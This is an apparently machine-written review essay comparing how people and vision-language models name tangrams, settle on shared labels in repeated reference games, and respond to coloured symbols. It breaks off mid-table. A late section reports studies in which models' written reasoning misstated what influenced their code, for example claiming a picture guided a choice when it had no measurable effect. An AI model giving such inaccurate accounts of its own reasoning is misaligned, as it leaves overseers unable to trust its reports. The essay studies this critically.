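Junker and Zarrieß placed each tangram shape in one tile of a two-by-two grid. The other three tiles held computer-generated photographs of one of ten kinds of scene, such as a kitchen, a street or the sea bottom, or plain patches of colour as a baseline. They kept the shape separate from the scene because its size and position there might have suggested what it was. For each of the 407 combinations of 37 shapes and 11 settings, ten people had to find the shape and say what kind of object it depicted. The researchers then reduced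 each description to a label, usually a noun, and merged synonyms using WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The table shows the labels for one shape in three of the settings, with the answers of the smallest and largest models.

| Beside the shape | People | LLaVA 7b | LLaVA 72b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | sink 5, bowl 2, crab 2, bathtub shape 1 | bathtub 6, rectangle 2, bathroom 2 | house 8, boat 1, bathtub 1 |
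| Beaches | crab 7, bathtub 1, bowl 1, bull 1 | sun 3, bird 2, diamond 2, boat 1, wave 1, house 1 | sailboat 4, house 3, boat 3 |
| Plain colour | crab 4, bowl 2, dog 1, seal 1, letter C 1, space ship 1 | house 3, square 2, diamond 2, triangle 1, parallelogram 1, box 1 | house 7, boat 3 |

Half of the people who saw the shape beside bathrooms called it a sink, and nobody did in the other two settings. "Crab" was most common beside beaches, but the difference, seven people against four, could easily arise by chance.

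To measure such changes across all the shapes, Junker and Zarrieß turned labels and scenes into lists of numbers in which related things lie close together, and computed

sim(d, s) = 2.5 × max(cos(d, s), 0)

for each label d and scene s, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Coherence is the average of these similarities over all the labels for a shape. Shift is the coherence of the labels people gave beside the scene, minus the coherence with that same scene of the labels they gave beside plain colour. Suppose "sink" had a cosine of 0.4 with "bathroom" and every other label had 0 (invented numbers). The shape in the table would then have a coherence of 0.5 beside bathrooms and 0 at baseline, and so a shift of 0.5. Its actual shift was 0.65, one of the highest in the study. Beside beaches it was only 0.17, because many people had already seen a crab without any help.

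On average, labels fit the scene better when people could see it. This held for all ten kinds of scene and for three ways of computing similarity, two that compared words and one that used CLIP to compare labels with the pictures themselves. The shifts were smaller with CLIP, which the researchers take as a sign that the scenes changed people's concepts and didn't merely trigger visual associations. That inference is weak, since cosine similarities from different systems aren't on a common scale.

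The same ten people gave all of the baseline answers, so their habits affect every shift score. Comparing labels between scenes doesn't depend on those ten people, and some labels were more frequent beside one scene than beside the others. "Mountain" made up 6% of all labels beside mountains, and "sink" 3% of those beside bathrooms. The evidence for "crab" is weaker here too, because across all 37 shapes it accounts for about 13 of the 370 labels beside beaches and about 10 of the 370 beside streets, which have no obvious connection to crabs.

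People's descriptions were still varied. The average SND was between 0.91 and 0.95 in every setting, and the most common label for a shape accounted for 22% to 28% of the answers. "Person" and "dog" remained common everywhere. A scene apparently made some interpretations easier to think of without eliminating the others. Some participants may also have taken the photographs as hints, since they had little other information.

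### The four models

The models were four sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, the family that includes the model Liu and colleagues used on the depression videos. Each model was first asked which tile held the tangram, then repeatedly to complete "The tangram depicts a ___" until it gave ten usable answers.

| | Share of the most common label | Labels people also gave for the same combination | Labels also in KiloGram for the same shape | "Mountain" beside mountains |
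|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22–28% | not reported | 34–40% | 6% |
| LLaVA 7b | 59% | 27% | 35% | 74% |
| LLaVA 13b | 37% | 21% | 34% | 35% |
| LLaVA 34b | 59% | 28% | 50% | 16% |
| LLaVA 72b | 79% | 26% | 55% | 65% |

Junker and Zarrieß conclude that the models capture neither the names people give nor how much those names vary. Both claims are plausible, but the numbers support them less firmly than they seem to.

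Fewer than 30% of the models' labels matched a human label for the same combination. The study doesn't report how often another person's labels would have matched, but for some shapes they rarely would. Ten people gave one combination ten different labels: pot, lighthouse, light, candle, torch, dagger, vase, house, lamp and mirror. LLaVA 72b labeled the same combination "house" seven times, which matched one person's label.

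The comparison with KiloGram includes a human baseline, and the two larger models' names overlapped with its descriptions more than people's did. This doesn't make the models' names more human, because an answer as ordinary as "house" probably appears somewhere among fifty or more descriptions of a shape.

The beach example is better evidence of a mismatch. The entropy of the human labels is about 1.36 bits and that of LLaVA 72b's is about 1.57, so the two sets of answers are about equally varied. But they have no label in common, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore 1 bit, the maximum. If the ten people are split into two groups of five, the divergence between the groups is always either 0.31 or 0.40, so the model is much further from the people than they are from each other. (For the shape with ten different names, two halves of the human answers would also diverge by 1 bit, and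 the same score for a model would mean nothing.)

The entropies are similar partly because LLaVA 72b's "sailboat" and "boat" count as different answers. If the two are merged, seven of its ten answers are boats and its entropy drops to 0.88 bits, well below the human figure.

### Ten answers from one model

Junker and Zarrieß generated the models' answers with nucleus sampling, which picks each word from the smallest set of most likely next words whose combined probability reaches p. They set p to 0.5, which removes a lot of variety.

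A model that had learned the human answers perfectly, and produced each label as a single word, would look much less varied than the people it had copied. Beside beaches, "crab" has 70% of the probability. Because that is already more than half, the model would always say crab. Beside bathrooms, it would always say sink. With plain colour, only crab and bowl would remain possible, and it would say crab two-thirds of the time. Real models build answers from pieces of words and can vary the wording before the noun, so the effect is less clear-cut in practice, but it goes in the same direction.

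The cutoff also affects the beach example. LLaVA 72b may have given "crab" almost as much probability as "boat" and still never have produced it. The absence of a shared label therefore shows only that "crab" wasn't among the model's most probable labels, not that the model couldn't recognise the shape as a crab.

Junker and Zarrieß acknowledge that the exact scores depend on sampling. But all four models had the same sampling setting, and their most common labels still made up from 37% to 79% of the answers, so sampling can't fully explain the scores.

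The procedure comes from *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024), which sampled model responses with a cutoff of p = 0.9 and compared them with the names people gave to photographed objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older LLaVA 1.5 scored about 0.5 for similarity to the human names. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to the overall results, which is some evidence that the cutoff does not explain the difference between model and human naming. But Testoni and colleagues concede that a single model is unlikely to reproduce the variety of many speakers.

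Ten samples from a model all come from one set of weights, whereas ten people bring different histories to a shape, and this is a more basic problem than the value of p. One person asked ten times would probably repeat their answers too.

Recent models have the same difficulty in other tasks. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a large set of psychology experiments on commonsense reasoning. When the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%.

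Raising a model's temperature, which makes its sampling more random, doesn't reliably make its answers vary as people's do. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's answers to a text task barely changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that a temperature of 2 brought two of three models fairly close to human variety in word associations, but their associations generally became less typical of people's as the temperature rose.

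A better approach may be to ask a model to predict the whole distribution of answers that a group of people would give. When Wu and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its median divergence from people on experiments with images was 0.14, compared with 0.29 for repeated samples. This tests how well the model predicts people's answers rather than how it would name the shape itself. The method would suit tangrams well, but nobody seems to have tried it on them.

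### The shape or the scene

Like people, the models gave labels that fit a scene better when the scene was shown. Some of this effect probably has little to do with the shape. When the shape appeared beside mountains, LLaVA 7b answered "mountain" in 74% of cases and LLaVA 72b in 65%, and Junker and Zarrieß suspect that the models were describing the photographs instead of naming the shape.

The coherence score can't distinguish a human-like effect of context from the error of naming the scene instead of the tangram. A model that made this error would get the highest possible score, 2.5, whenever the researchers compared its label with the word for the scene. The researchers also instructed the models to ignore the other tiles, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would show no shift and would seem unlike people.

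Trouble finding the tangram explains only part of the problem. LLaVA 7b often picked the wrong tile, and in grids with plain colours it was right only 57% of the time. But LLaVA 72b found the tangram in every grid with mountains and still mostly answered "mountain". In grids with plain colours, "mountain" was not among its five most common labels.

Models of this family can also respond to context more sensibly. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed five LLaVA models the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Adding "It's Easter" to the question made a rabbit answer more likely, but when the picture clearly showed only a duck, hints towards the rabbit had almost no effect.

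SceneGram lacks a control of this kind. A simple one would replace the tangram with an unmistakable picture of something else, such as a dog, and keep the three mountain tiles. A model that still answered "mountain" would be describing those tiles instead of the dog.

LLaVA 72b's other common answer was "house", which it gave in 54% to 71% of cases beside the nine other kinds of scene and in 59% beside plain colour. The answer therefore depended little on the setting or, apparently, on the shape. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with Gemma-3-12B in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. The model at first couldn't produce distinct descriptions for different tangrams, so before going on with their study they fine-tuned it on human descriptions of tangrams. They trained only the part that processes images, which suggests that the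 difficulty was at least partly visual.

LLaVA 7b tended towards geometry instead. With plain colour, diamond, triangle and square made up 36% of its labels, whereas people's five most common labels were person, dog, horse, bird and snake. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Groups of 24 described a single tangram over 40 rounds. When a large majority of the group were people, the final descriptions used words like "rabbit" and "sit". When a large majority were the model's agents, the descriptions used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale for comparisons with real things, the mostly human groups scored 0.80 and the mostly agent groups 0.05. These descriptions came after many exchanges, so they don't show what the model would say on its own. But the agents' descriptions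 were also more alike than people's before any exchange.

### Fine-tuning and newer tests

SceneGram didn't include any training. In 2022, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two earlier models, CLIP and ViLT, on an easier task, in which a model or a person reads a description and picks the matching tangram out of ten. ViLT processes the image and the text together in a single network. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on shapes that weren't in the training data, where guessing would give 10%.

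| Material | CLIP before | CLIP after | ViLT before | ViLT after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole shape, all pieces black | 16.1 | 43.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| The same, with parts such as "head" named and coloured | 15.0 | 45.4 | 10.7 | 75.2 | 63.0 |

Training closed most of the gap with people, and ViLT passed their average when it could match the parts named in a description to coloured parts of a shape. The human scores were low partly because the descriptions came from people who had seen one shape alone, so a set of ten could easily contain two shapes that look like birds. Some participants also seem to have paid little attention to the parts, and the better group of participants averaged 83.8%. The models had trained on about 6,600 example games, whereas people had ten practice trials.

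Choosing a shape for a given name is also a different skill from naming one. A model could learn to match "crab", "sink" and "bowl" to the same shape and still produce "house" every time it had to name that shape.

Without further training, CLIP-type models are much less accurate than people at matching descriptions to abstract shapes. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) tested six of these models on twelve tangrams, using descriptions people had written to help a partner find the right shape. Human accuracy was about 77% to 80%, while the models scored between 15% and 39%, with the larger version of SigLIP scoring highest. Telling CLIP in the prompt that the picture was a black tangram silhouette lowered its accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, whereas asking LLaVA to identify the style first had helped it with sketches. Bingham suggests that the added words made the descriptions more alike, and so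 harder for CLIP to tell apart.

CLIP also did worse on shapes with a higher naming divergence, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 for the larger version). If everybody describes a shape differently, many of the descriptions will be unusual, and another person might have trouble with them too. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the same shapes are hard to interpret for CLIP and for people.

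None of Bingham's six models can hold a conversation, and nobody appears to have repeated SceneGram with a VLM from 2026. The closest newer evidence covers only whether models can recognise the shapes. In *TangramPuzzle* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro recognised 98.7% of assembled tangram outlines, GPT-5.2 77.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51.2%. If Gemini called nearly every shape a house, poor perception of the outlines would no longer explain it well.

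## Repeated reference games between partners

Someone who names a tangram alone can't be misunderstood by a partner. In a reference game, one player describes a target so that another can pick it out from several pictures, and a name is good if the partner picks the right one. When the same two players return to the same shape, they can also build on what they said about it before. A model with odd first impressions of a shape could still do well at this, provided it adopted whatever name had worked. (The messages here are all in words. The next section covers games in which models exchange pictures.)

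### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued in *Referring as a collaborative process* that speakers and listeners establish references together. They argued against what they called the literary model, in which a speaker chooses a phrase much as a writer does for a distant reader. In their model, the speaker presents a phrase and the listener accepts it, questions it or replaces it. The two move on once both believe the listener has understood, which the listener often signals by letting the conversation continue. In one example, a visitor plans to stay "til uh Monday", the other person checks that this means a week from tomorrow, and the visitor confirms it.

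In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve tangrams. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in the director's order. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that partners try to minimise their joint effort, so a speaker may use more words if that saves the listener from asking several questions.

Effort falls when a shape comes up again. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, give the example of a player who first describes "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and later needs only "the dinosaur". Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. The partners agree for the time being to see the shape as a dinosaur, and they can change the name later. In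 one of Brennan and Clark's studies, people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time, although partners within a conversation usually settled on one. (Some of the studies below call pacts "ad hoc conventions".)

*When conceptual pacts are broken*, a study of how listeners react when a speaker abandons an agreed name, distinguishes two reasons partners might repeat a name. They may have formed a pact, meaning they agreed on a way of seeing the object, or they may only be following a precedent because they have come to associate the name with the object. A model that copies its previous description from the transcript also follows a precedent, so a short, repeated label is better evidence of a pact if it depends on what these two partners did together.

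### Understanding short labels without writing them

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested multimodal models in repeated reference games, using sets of four photographs and simulated partners based on human games. The models could often understand a partner whose messages became shorter. As speakers, however, they kept writing detailed descriptions when these were no longer much needed, and Vaduguru and colleagues note that only heavy-handed prompting changed this.

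Descriptions of tangrams are very ambiguous, which makes it easier to see what else a listener relies on. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, gave four open models the messages from human games with twelve tangrams and asked which shape each message described. Without earlier messages, the models did only slightly better than chance (8.3%). Their accuracy rose to about 80% when they also received the preceding messages from the same game, with the correct answers, but only to between 30% and 50% with messages from other games. Accuracy also stayed low when the researchers removed the messages about the target shape from the same game's history.

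The models were therefore using names specific to a particular group of players. They may have done so by finding an earlier message with similar words and copying its answer. In the codebook studies, a comparable method, a vote among similar labelled texts, reproduced most of a model's gains. People who read the same messages learned only whether their own choices were right, so they had less to copy from. The models also had trouble with different messages than people did. When the messages came in their original order, the correlation between model and human accuracy was .10 to .27, compared with .42 between two halves of the human group.

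Outsiders who read the human players' messages out of order did best on those from the second round and tended to do worse on later ones, when the names the players used had become more idiosyncratic.

Newer models have played both roles. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other five times. After every turn, both partners found out which shape had been the target, then swapped roles.

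| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per message at the start | Words per message at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies gained more accuracy from repetition than human pairs did, but GPT-5's messages barely got shorter. Comparisons such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs and 5% in GPT-5 pairs, which mostly used geometry or combined it with a comparison. Some other models gave tangrams geometric names outside conversation, so this tendency is apparently not limited to those models.

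Mixed pairs, in which a person played with GPT-5, had the most trouble. When GPT-5 described shapes to a person, it reused its earlier wording about as much after a failure as after a success. Jones and colleagues then told it to use comparisons, write very briefly and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, but their accuracy improved only a little and remained clearly lower. With the same prompt, two copies of GPT-5 were brief, consistent and accurate. Message length therefore can't have been the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the shapes, which two copies of one model have from the start.

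### When a model gets shorter

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams and got a worse result from GPT-5.2. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% in four rounds, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. Accuracy dropped fastest, by about 15 percentage points per round, when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. Some of these errors occurred because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds.

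The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2 paired together, as one would expect if similar interpretations help, but each combination played only one or two games.

Memory may explain part of the decline. GPT-5.2 had the text of earlier rounds but not their pictures, so it couldn't check which basket an old description had referred to. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the old pictures in the prompt, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 then stayed accurate over five rounds. (They had also corrected the program that ran the games, so the pictures may not deserve all the credit.)

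Their main question was why the GPT-5 pairs had shortened their messages in one study and the GPT-5.2 pairs hadn't in the other, and the answer seems to be the prompt. When told only to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710. When the director was explicitly told to shorten its descriptions from round to round, these figures were 63% and 76% lower. GPT-5.5 ended up using labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and its accuracy was still 97.5%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole change.

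GPT-5.5 could produce short labels, but a general request for concision didn't lead it to do so. With the explicit prompt, most of the brevity was there in the first round, before the partners had any history. GPT-5.5 used about 59 words to describe twelve baskets in that round, or about five per basket, and 33 in the last. Two people usually need longer descriptions at first to find out what the other sees.

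### Partners and strangers

Two copies of a model might use the same words even if they had never played together. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing real partners with strangers. They took 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play an adapted version in writing. Both versions used a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, with one highlighted for the describer. Partners swapped roles after each correct guess.

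The agents couldn't click on a piece, so every piece had a two-letter tag. The guesser chose a piece by giving its tag to the program that ran the game. Neither agent was allowed to mention a tag to the other, and the session ended if one did.

The agents succeeded in 95.03% of rounds and people in 99.79%. These rates are a weaker measure of communication than they seem, because players could try again after a wrong guess. The agents had 45 unsuccessful rounds, the same as the number of sessions, and every session ended with an agent mentioning a tag, so the failures were probably those final rounds. This would also explain why the failures came late in the sessions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a growing need for shared history.

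The difference in length is easier to interpret. When a piece came up for the second time, people's descriptions shrank from 29 words to 15 on average, while the agents' shrank from 72 to 69. The agents' shorter sessions can't explain this difference, because it appeared at the first repetition.

To create the strangers, a program built pseudo-pairs:

1. It took a round from one pair and looked for a round from a different pair that involved the same shape and came at about the same point in the game.
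2. Where possible, it also matched the number of turns and whether the round had succeeded.
3. It put the two rounds together and repeated the search with the next round.

Both players in a pseudo-pair may have described the shape before, but never to each other. If real partners' wording overlaps because of their shared history, pseudo-pairs should overlap less. The researchers measured overlap as the share of turns containing a word or phrase that both partners used, excluding very common words and treating close variants as the same.

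| | Real partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 20% | close to 0% |
| GPT-5 agents | 97.9% | 98.2% |

For people, the odds of shared wording in a turn were 6.85 times as high with a real partner as with a stranger. The agents showed no reliable difference. Their wording overlapped almost completely in both cases, so the overlap isn't evidence of a pact.

The evidence is weaker that the agents made no use of their partners' words. An average agent turn had 59 words, compared with 7 for a person. Two descriptions of that length will almost always share some words, so a special name that only one pair used would hardly affect the score. When the researchers instead measured how much shared wording each round contained, real agent pairs differed modestly from pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds. Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs must also have used the history of their games to get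 from 56% to 99%, but nobody tested whether a copy from another game would have understood them just as well.

The measured difference between human partners and strangers may be somewhat too large. Real human pairs played 78 rounds on average and pseudo-pairs only 10, so real partners had many more chances to repeat each other. The agents' averages were closer, at 20 and 12. All the agents also saw boards from the same recorded game, whereas the program matched human strangers only by a piece's outline, so one might have been describing an orange dinosaur and the other a green one. Still, shared wording between human partners rose from about 10% to 30% of turns in the first 30 rounds, while it stayed near zero between strangers, so having the same partner very probably did matter.

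### Mistaking possible for established common ground

A speaker who relies on a short label has to judge whether it is already part of the partners' common ground, meaning what both believe they share. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested this judgment on recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. In one case, the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only one, so they can both talk about "the parked van" and mean different vans.

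The models were given a conversation and predicted whether the two people currently understood a marked phrase in the same way. The two people shared an understanding of 72.1% of the 13,077 phrases. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B, the model studied most closely, performed when given different information.

| Given to the model | Answered "shared" | Correct when shared | Correct when not shared |
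|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| With both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| With the guide's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| With a written account of how the maps differ | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| With two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

Adding the maps made the model better at recognising shared understanding but worse at noticing when it was missing. The written account had almost the same effect, so the maps' content, rather than the use of pictures, caused the change. Li and colleagues conclude that if both people could be talking about a landmark, the model treats it as one they have already agreed on.

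"Overestimate" needs some qualification, though. With both maps, the model's overall accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, and it answered "shared" about as often as it should have because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. But it accepted almost half of the unshared cases, often with high confidence, which supports the researchers' reading. With only one map, it also said "shared" too often overall.

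Most of the unshared cases were phrases that the follower hadn't yet understood or confirmed. Only 239 were real misunderstandings like the one about the vans, and adding both maps did not reliably change the model's accuracy on those.

With maps, four of the five models answered "shared" more often, but Qwen3-VL-4B did so less often, and Gemma 3 12B rarely gave that answer either way. All five were fairly small open models. They also only overheard the conversations, so they couldn't ask which van somebody meant. People who overhear a conversation understand it less well than those taking part, so the study doesn't show how a model would judge common ground with its own partner.

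### Training for success and brevity

Prompting can make a model brief only if the prompt asks for brevity. Vaduguru and colleagues instead used simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model to train models to become brief when the game allowed it. An earlier method trained language models on repeated references in television scripts.

Each game had four pictures and 20 turns. On each turn, the speaker wrote four candidate messages about the target, and the listener tried to identify it from each one. Training made the speaker prefer the shortest message that had led to a correct guess over every candidate that was longer or had failed.

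In an invented example, the four candidates are "bird", "bird with a triangle tail", "bird flying left with one wing raised" and "animal", and only "animal" fails. Training then favours "bird" over the other three. Early in a game with two birdlike shapes, "bird" might also fail, and training would favour the longer message about the tail. Later the listener can look back at which shape the speaker called a bird, so the short message may be enough. The program never compared messages from different turns, so it didn't directly reward the speaker for using fewer words than last time.

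The researchers then tested the speakers, based on Gemma 3 12B, with human listeners and new pictures.

| Pictures | Change in message length over a game | Change in success over a game |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | −41% | +16% (+15% in the paper's abstract) |
| Tangrams | −29% | +27% |

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy for photographs or say whether the gains in success are relative increases or percentage points. Either way, listeners did better with fewer words. By the fourth repetition, they also answered 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams. People get faster as they become familiar with the pictures, but on the last repetition listeners also answered this speaker faster than the untrained or differently trained speakers.

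The speaker needed both parts of the reward. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate than the one trained for both, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. A speaker trained only for brevity wrote short messages that left model listeners close to chance accuracy on photographs. The researchers didn't test that version with people, presumably because they saw little point in doing so.

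The tangram result depended partly on how the model produced its text. When the speakers always chose the most likely next word, they gave the same description of a tangram every time. The researchers therefore sampled from the likely words, which let shorter descriptions appear.

Some people did not shorten their messages in this game. Among human speakers using the same interface, 9 of 30 with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams kept introducing new words instead of settling on a consistent description. A trained model could therefore fit the textbook account of a pact better than many of the people it is supposed to resemble.

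### Is the trained behaviour a pact?

The trained speaker shortens its messages and reuses earlier words, as people do when they form a pact. But Vaduguru and colleagues didn't test whether it used different wording with its partner than with a stranger, so they can't say whether the names were specific to that partnership.

There is some reason to doubt that they did for photographs. The speaker always chose its most likely next word in those games, so two listeners who saw the same pictures in the same order and made the same guesses would have received identical messages. A short description of one photograph among four may also be clear to a new listener.

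The listener's role was also limited. Clicking on the right picture could count as accepting a description, and a wrong guess could affect the next description, but the listener couldn't suggest "the dinosaur" or object to it. This ruled out much of what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs meant by collaboration.

The evidence so far supports calling this efficient use of precedent, but not yet a "pact". The pseudo-pair test would be more informative here than it was for GPT-5, because short messages leave more room for partners and strangers to differ. Another test would be to swap the listeners of two games with the same tangrams halfway through. If the listeners understood the other game's short labels as well as their own game's, the labels wouldn't have depended on who had played with whom.

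## Coloured symbols and drawings as messages

The partners in these games sent each other words, but they could also send pictures. A picture can also change what a model does even when the model isn't asked to name the picture. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, studied both possibilities with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They first put simple coloured shapes beside tasks with no obvious connection to them, then had models make pictures for a receiver model to interpret. They describe the findings as preliminary.

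### A heart beside a coding problem

The main task was to write a function that lists the values in a binary tree, a data structure in which each item branches into at most two others. A programmer can use recursion, where the function calls itself on each smaller branch, or iteration, where it works through the tree in a loop. Both are valid. The prompt began with a picture of a coloured shape and told the model to choose one of the two strategies "looking at the provided image". Each model wrote 20 solutions per picture, and the measure was

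ΔP(recursion) = P(recursion with the picture) − P(recursion without a picture)

The researchers tried 24 shapes in 12 colours, or 288 symbols.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive solutions without a picture | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| With one of its most effective symbols | 100% (red heart) | 90% (yellow checkmark) | 100% (red heart) |
| Average ΔP(recursion) over the symbols | +0.19 | +0.01 | +0.05 |

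A red heart moved two models from never using recursion to always using it, but most symbols had much smaller effects. The effective symbols were often not the ones a programmer would expect. Triangles of any colour raised Claude's use of recursion by 83 percentage points on average, while an arrow that splits in two, which resembles a function dividing its work, had no such effect.

Only some pictures produced the effect. Random noise and photographs of animals left Claude and GPT-5.4 at 0% and lowered Gemini's share slightly. Shuffling a symbol's pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the shape, greatly weakened the effect in Claude and Gemini. For the strongest symbols, replacing the picture with a caption such as "an image of a pink heart", repeated until it took up as much of the prompt, had little effect. Across all symbols, the correlation between a caption's effect and its picture's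 effect was only −0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Gemini.

The comparison with photographs is weaker for GPT-5.4 than it looks, because it included only 20 photographs. About 9% of the GPT-5.4 reasoning records that the researchers analysed came from symbols with a noticeable effect. If 9% of photographs also had a noticeable effect, a random sample of 20 would include no such photographs about 15% of the time.

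The wording of the prompt also matters. Telling a model to choose a strategy while showing it a picture encourages it to treat the picture as a hint. GPT-5.4 did this when shown a heart, writing in its reasoning that the prompt "emphasizes choosing a strategy based on the image". When the researchers dropped the word "choose" and asked for code "based on the provided image" using either strategy, the effect nearly disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.4, but Gemini still responded to much the same shapes.

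But some symbols also had an effect when the prompt didn't mention the picture and told the model to choose by personal preference. With this prompt, the largest increases were 100 percentage points for Claude, 60 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.4, mostly with different symbols from before. So Claude and GPT-5.4 seem to show the effect only when asked to choose, even if they aren't told to look at the picture.

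### What the models said the symbols meant

Tartaglini and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a symbol suggested recursion or iteration. The table shows four of Claude's answers.

| Symbol | Claude's explanation, shortened | Share of answers "recursion" | ΔP(recursion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Programmers joke that love is self-referential | 100% | +1.00 |
| Triangle | A plain shape with no smaller copies inside it | 0% | +1.00 |
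| Branching arrow | A problem splits into subproblems | 100% | 0 |
| Forward arrow | Progress goes step by step | 0% | 0 |

Across the symbols, the correlation between stated meaning and effect on the code was 0.22 for Claude, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-5.4. Squaring these correlations shows that stated meaning accounted for only about 5% to 10% of the variation in effect.

This doesn't quite show that the models were wrong about themselves. The question was what the symbol suggested, and a person could sensibly say that a triangle suggests nothing recursive without predicting what they would do with one in front of them. The position of the picture mattered as well. When it came at the end of the prompt, after the coding problem, spirals and branching arrows became the strongest symbols for Claude and GPT-5.4, much closer to what these models said the symbols meant. A picture at the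 start may have its effect before the model has read what the choice is about. (The researchers suggest this explanation but haven't tested it.)

The models' written reasoning seemed to show a similar gap. When a symbol changed Gemini's share of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points, Gemini dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of its reasoning records. Many of these dismissals may have been correct, though. Gemini's baseline share was 40%, and with 20 solutions per symbol, the share would change that much by chance in roughly 40% to 50% of cases even if the symbol had no effect.

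GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. For symbols with no measured effect, 74.7% of its records included a claim that the picture had guided the choice. In one of them, GPT-5.4 interpreted a big pink X as meaning that recursion wasn't allowed and chose iteration. Tartaglini and colleagues count this as a false report, but GPT-5.4 always chose iteration when there was no picture, so a symbol that pushed it towards iteration could not have changed the score. Cases like Claude's triangle are therefore the clearest evidence of a gap between explanation and behaviour, because the effect was as large as possible and the stated meaning implied the opposite choice.

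*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a similar weakness without using pictures. Twelve models predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04 when they got only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When they saw the test questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their predictions worked about as well (0.28), so the models seem to have used general knowledge of AI systems rather than knowledge of themselves. A similar control would be useful for the symbols. If Claude's stated meanings predicted GPT-5.4's code as well as they predicted Claude's own, even the weak correlation of 0.22 wouldn't be a sign of self-knowledge.

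### Pictures made for a receiver

In the first communication game, a sender had to use a picture to get a receiver, another copy of the same model, to follow a given strategy. The sender could pick a symbol from the library or write code that drew a picture without any text. It had up to 20 attempts, and after each one it saw what the receiver did in ten runs.

Claude mostly sent spirals, infinity signs and arrows to suggest recursion, although hearts and triangles worked best on it. With symbols, Gemini needed an average of 1.3 attempts to succeed, Claude 5.2 and GPT-5.4 14.0. Claude and Gemini succeeded much more quickly with free drawing, but GPT-5.4 did not.

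The second game was closer to ordinary communication. The sender had to convey a concept, such as art, or a three-sentence story, such as one about a knight who pulls a thorn from a dragon's paw. The receiver chose among four concepts or four stories. With symbols, the sender could use one shape for a concept and up to five for a story. The sender had at most five attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if the receiver chose correctly in all ten runs. The table gives the percentage of games won on the first attempt.

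| Message | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, free drawing | 93.0 | 91.5 | 78.2 |
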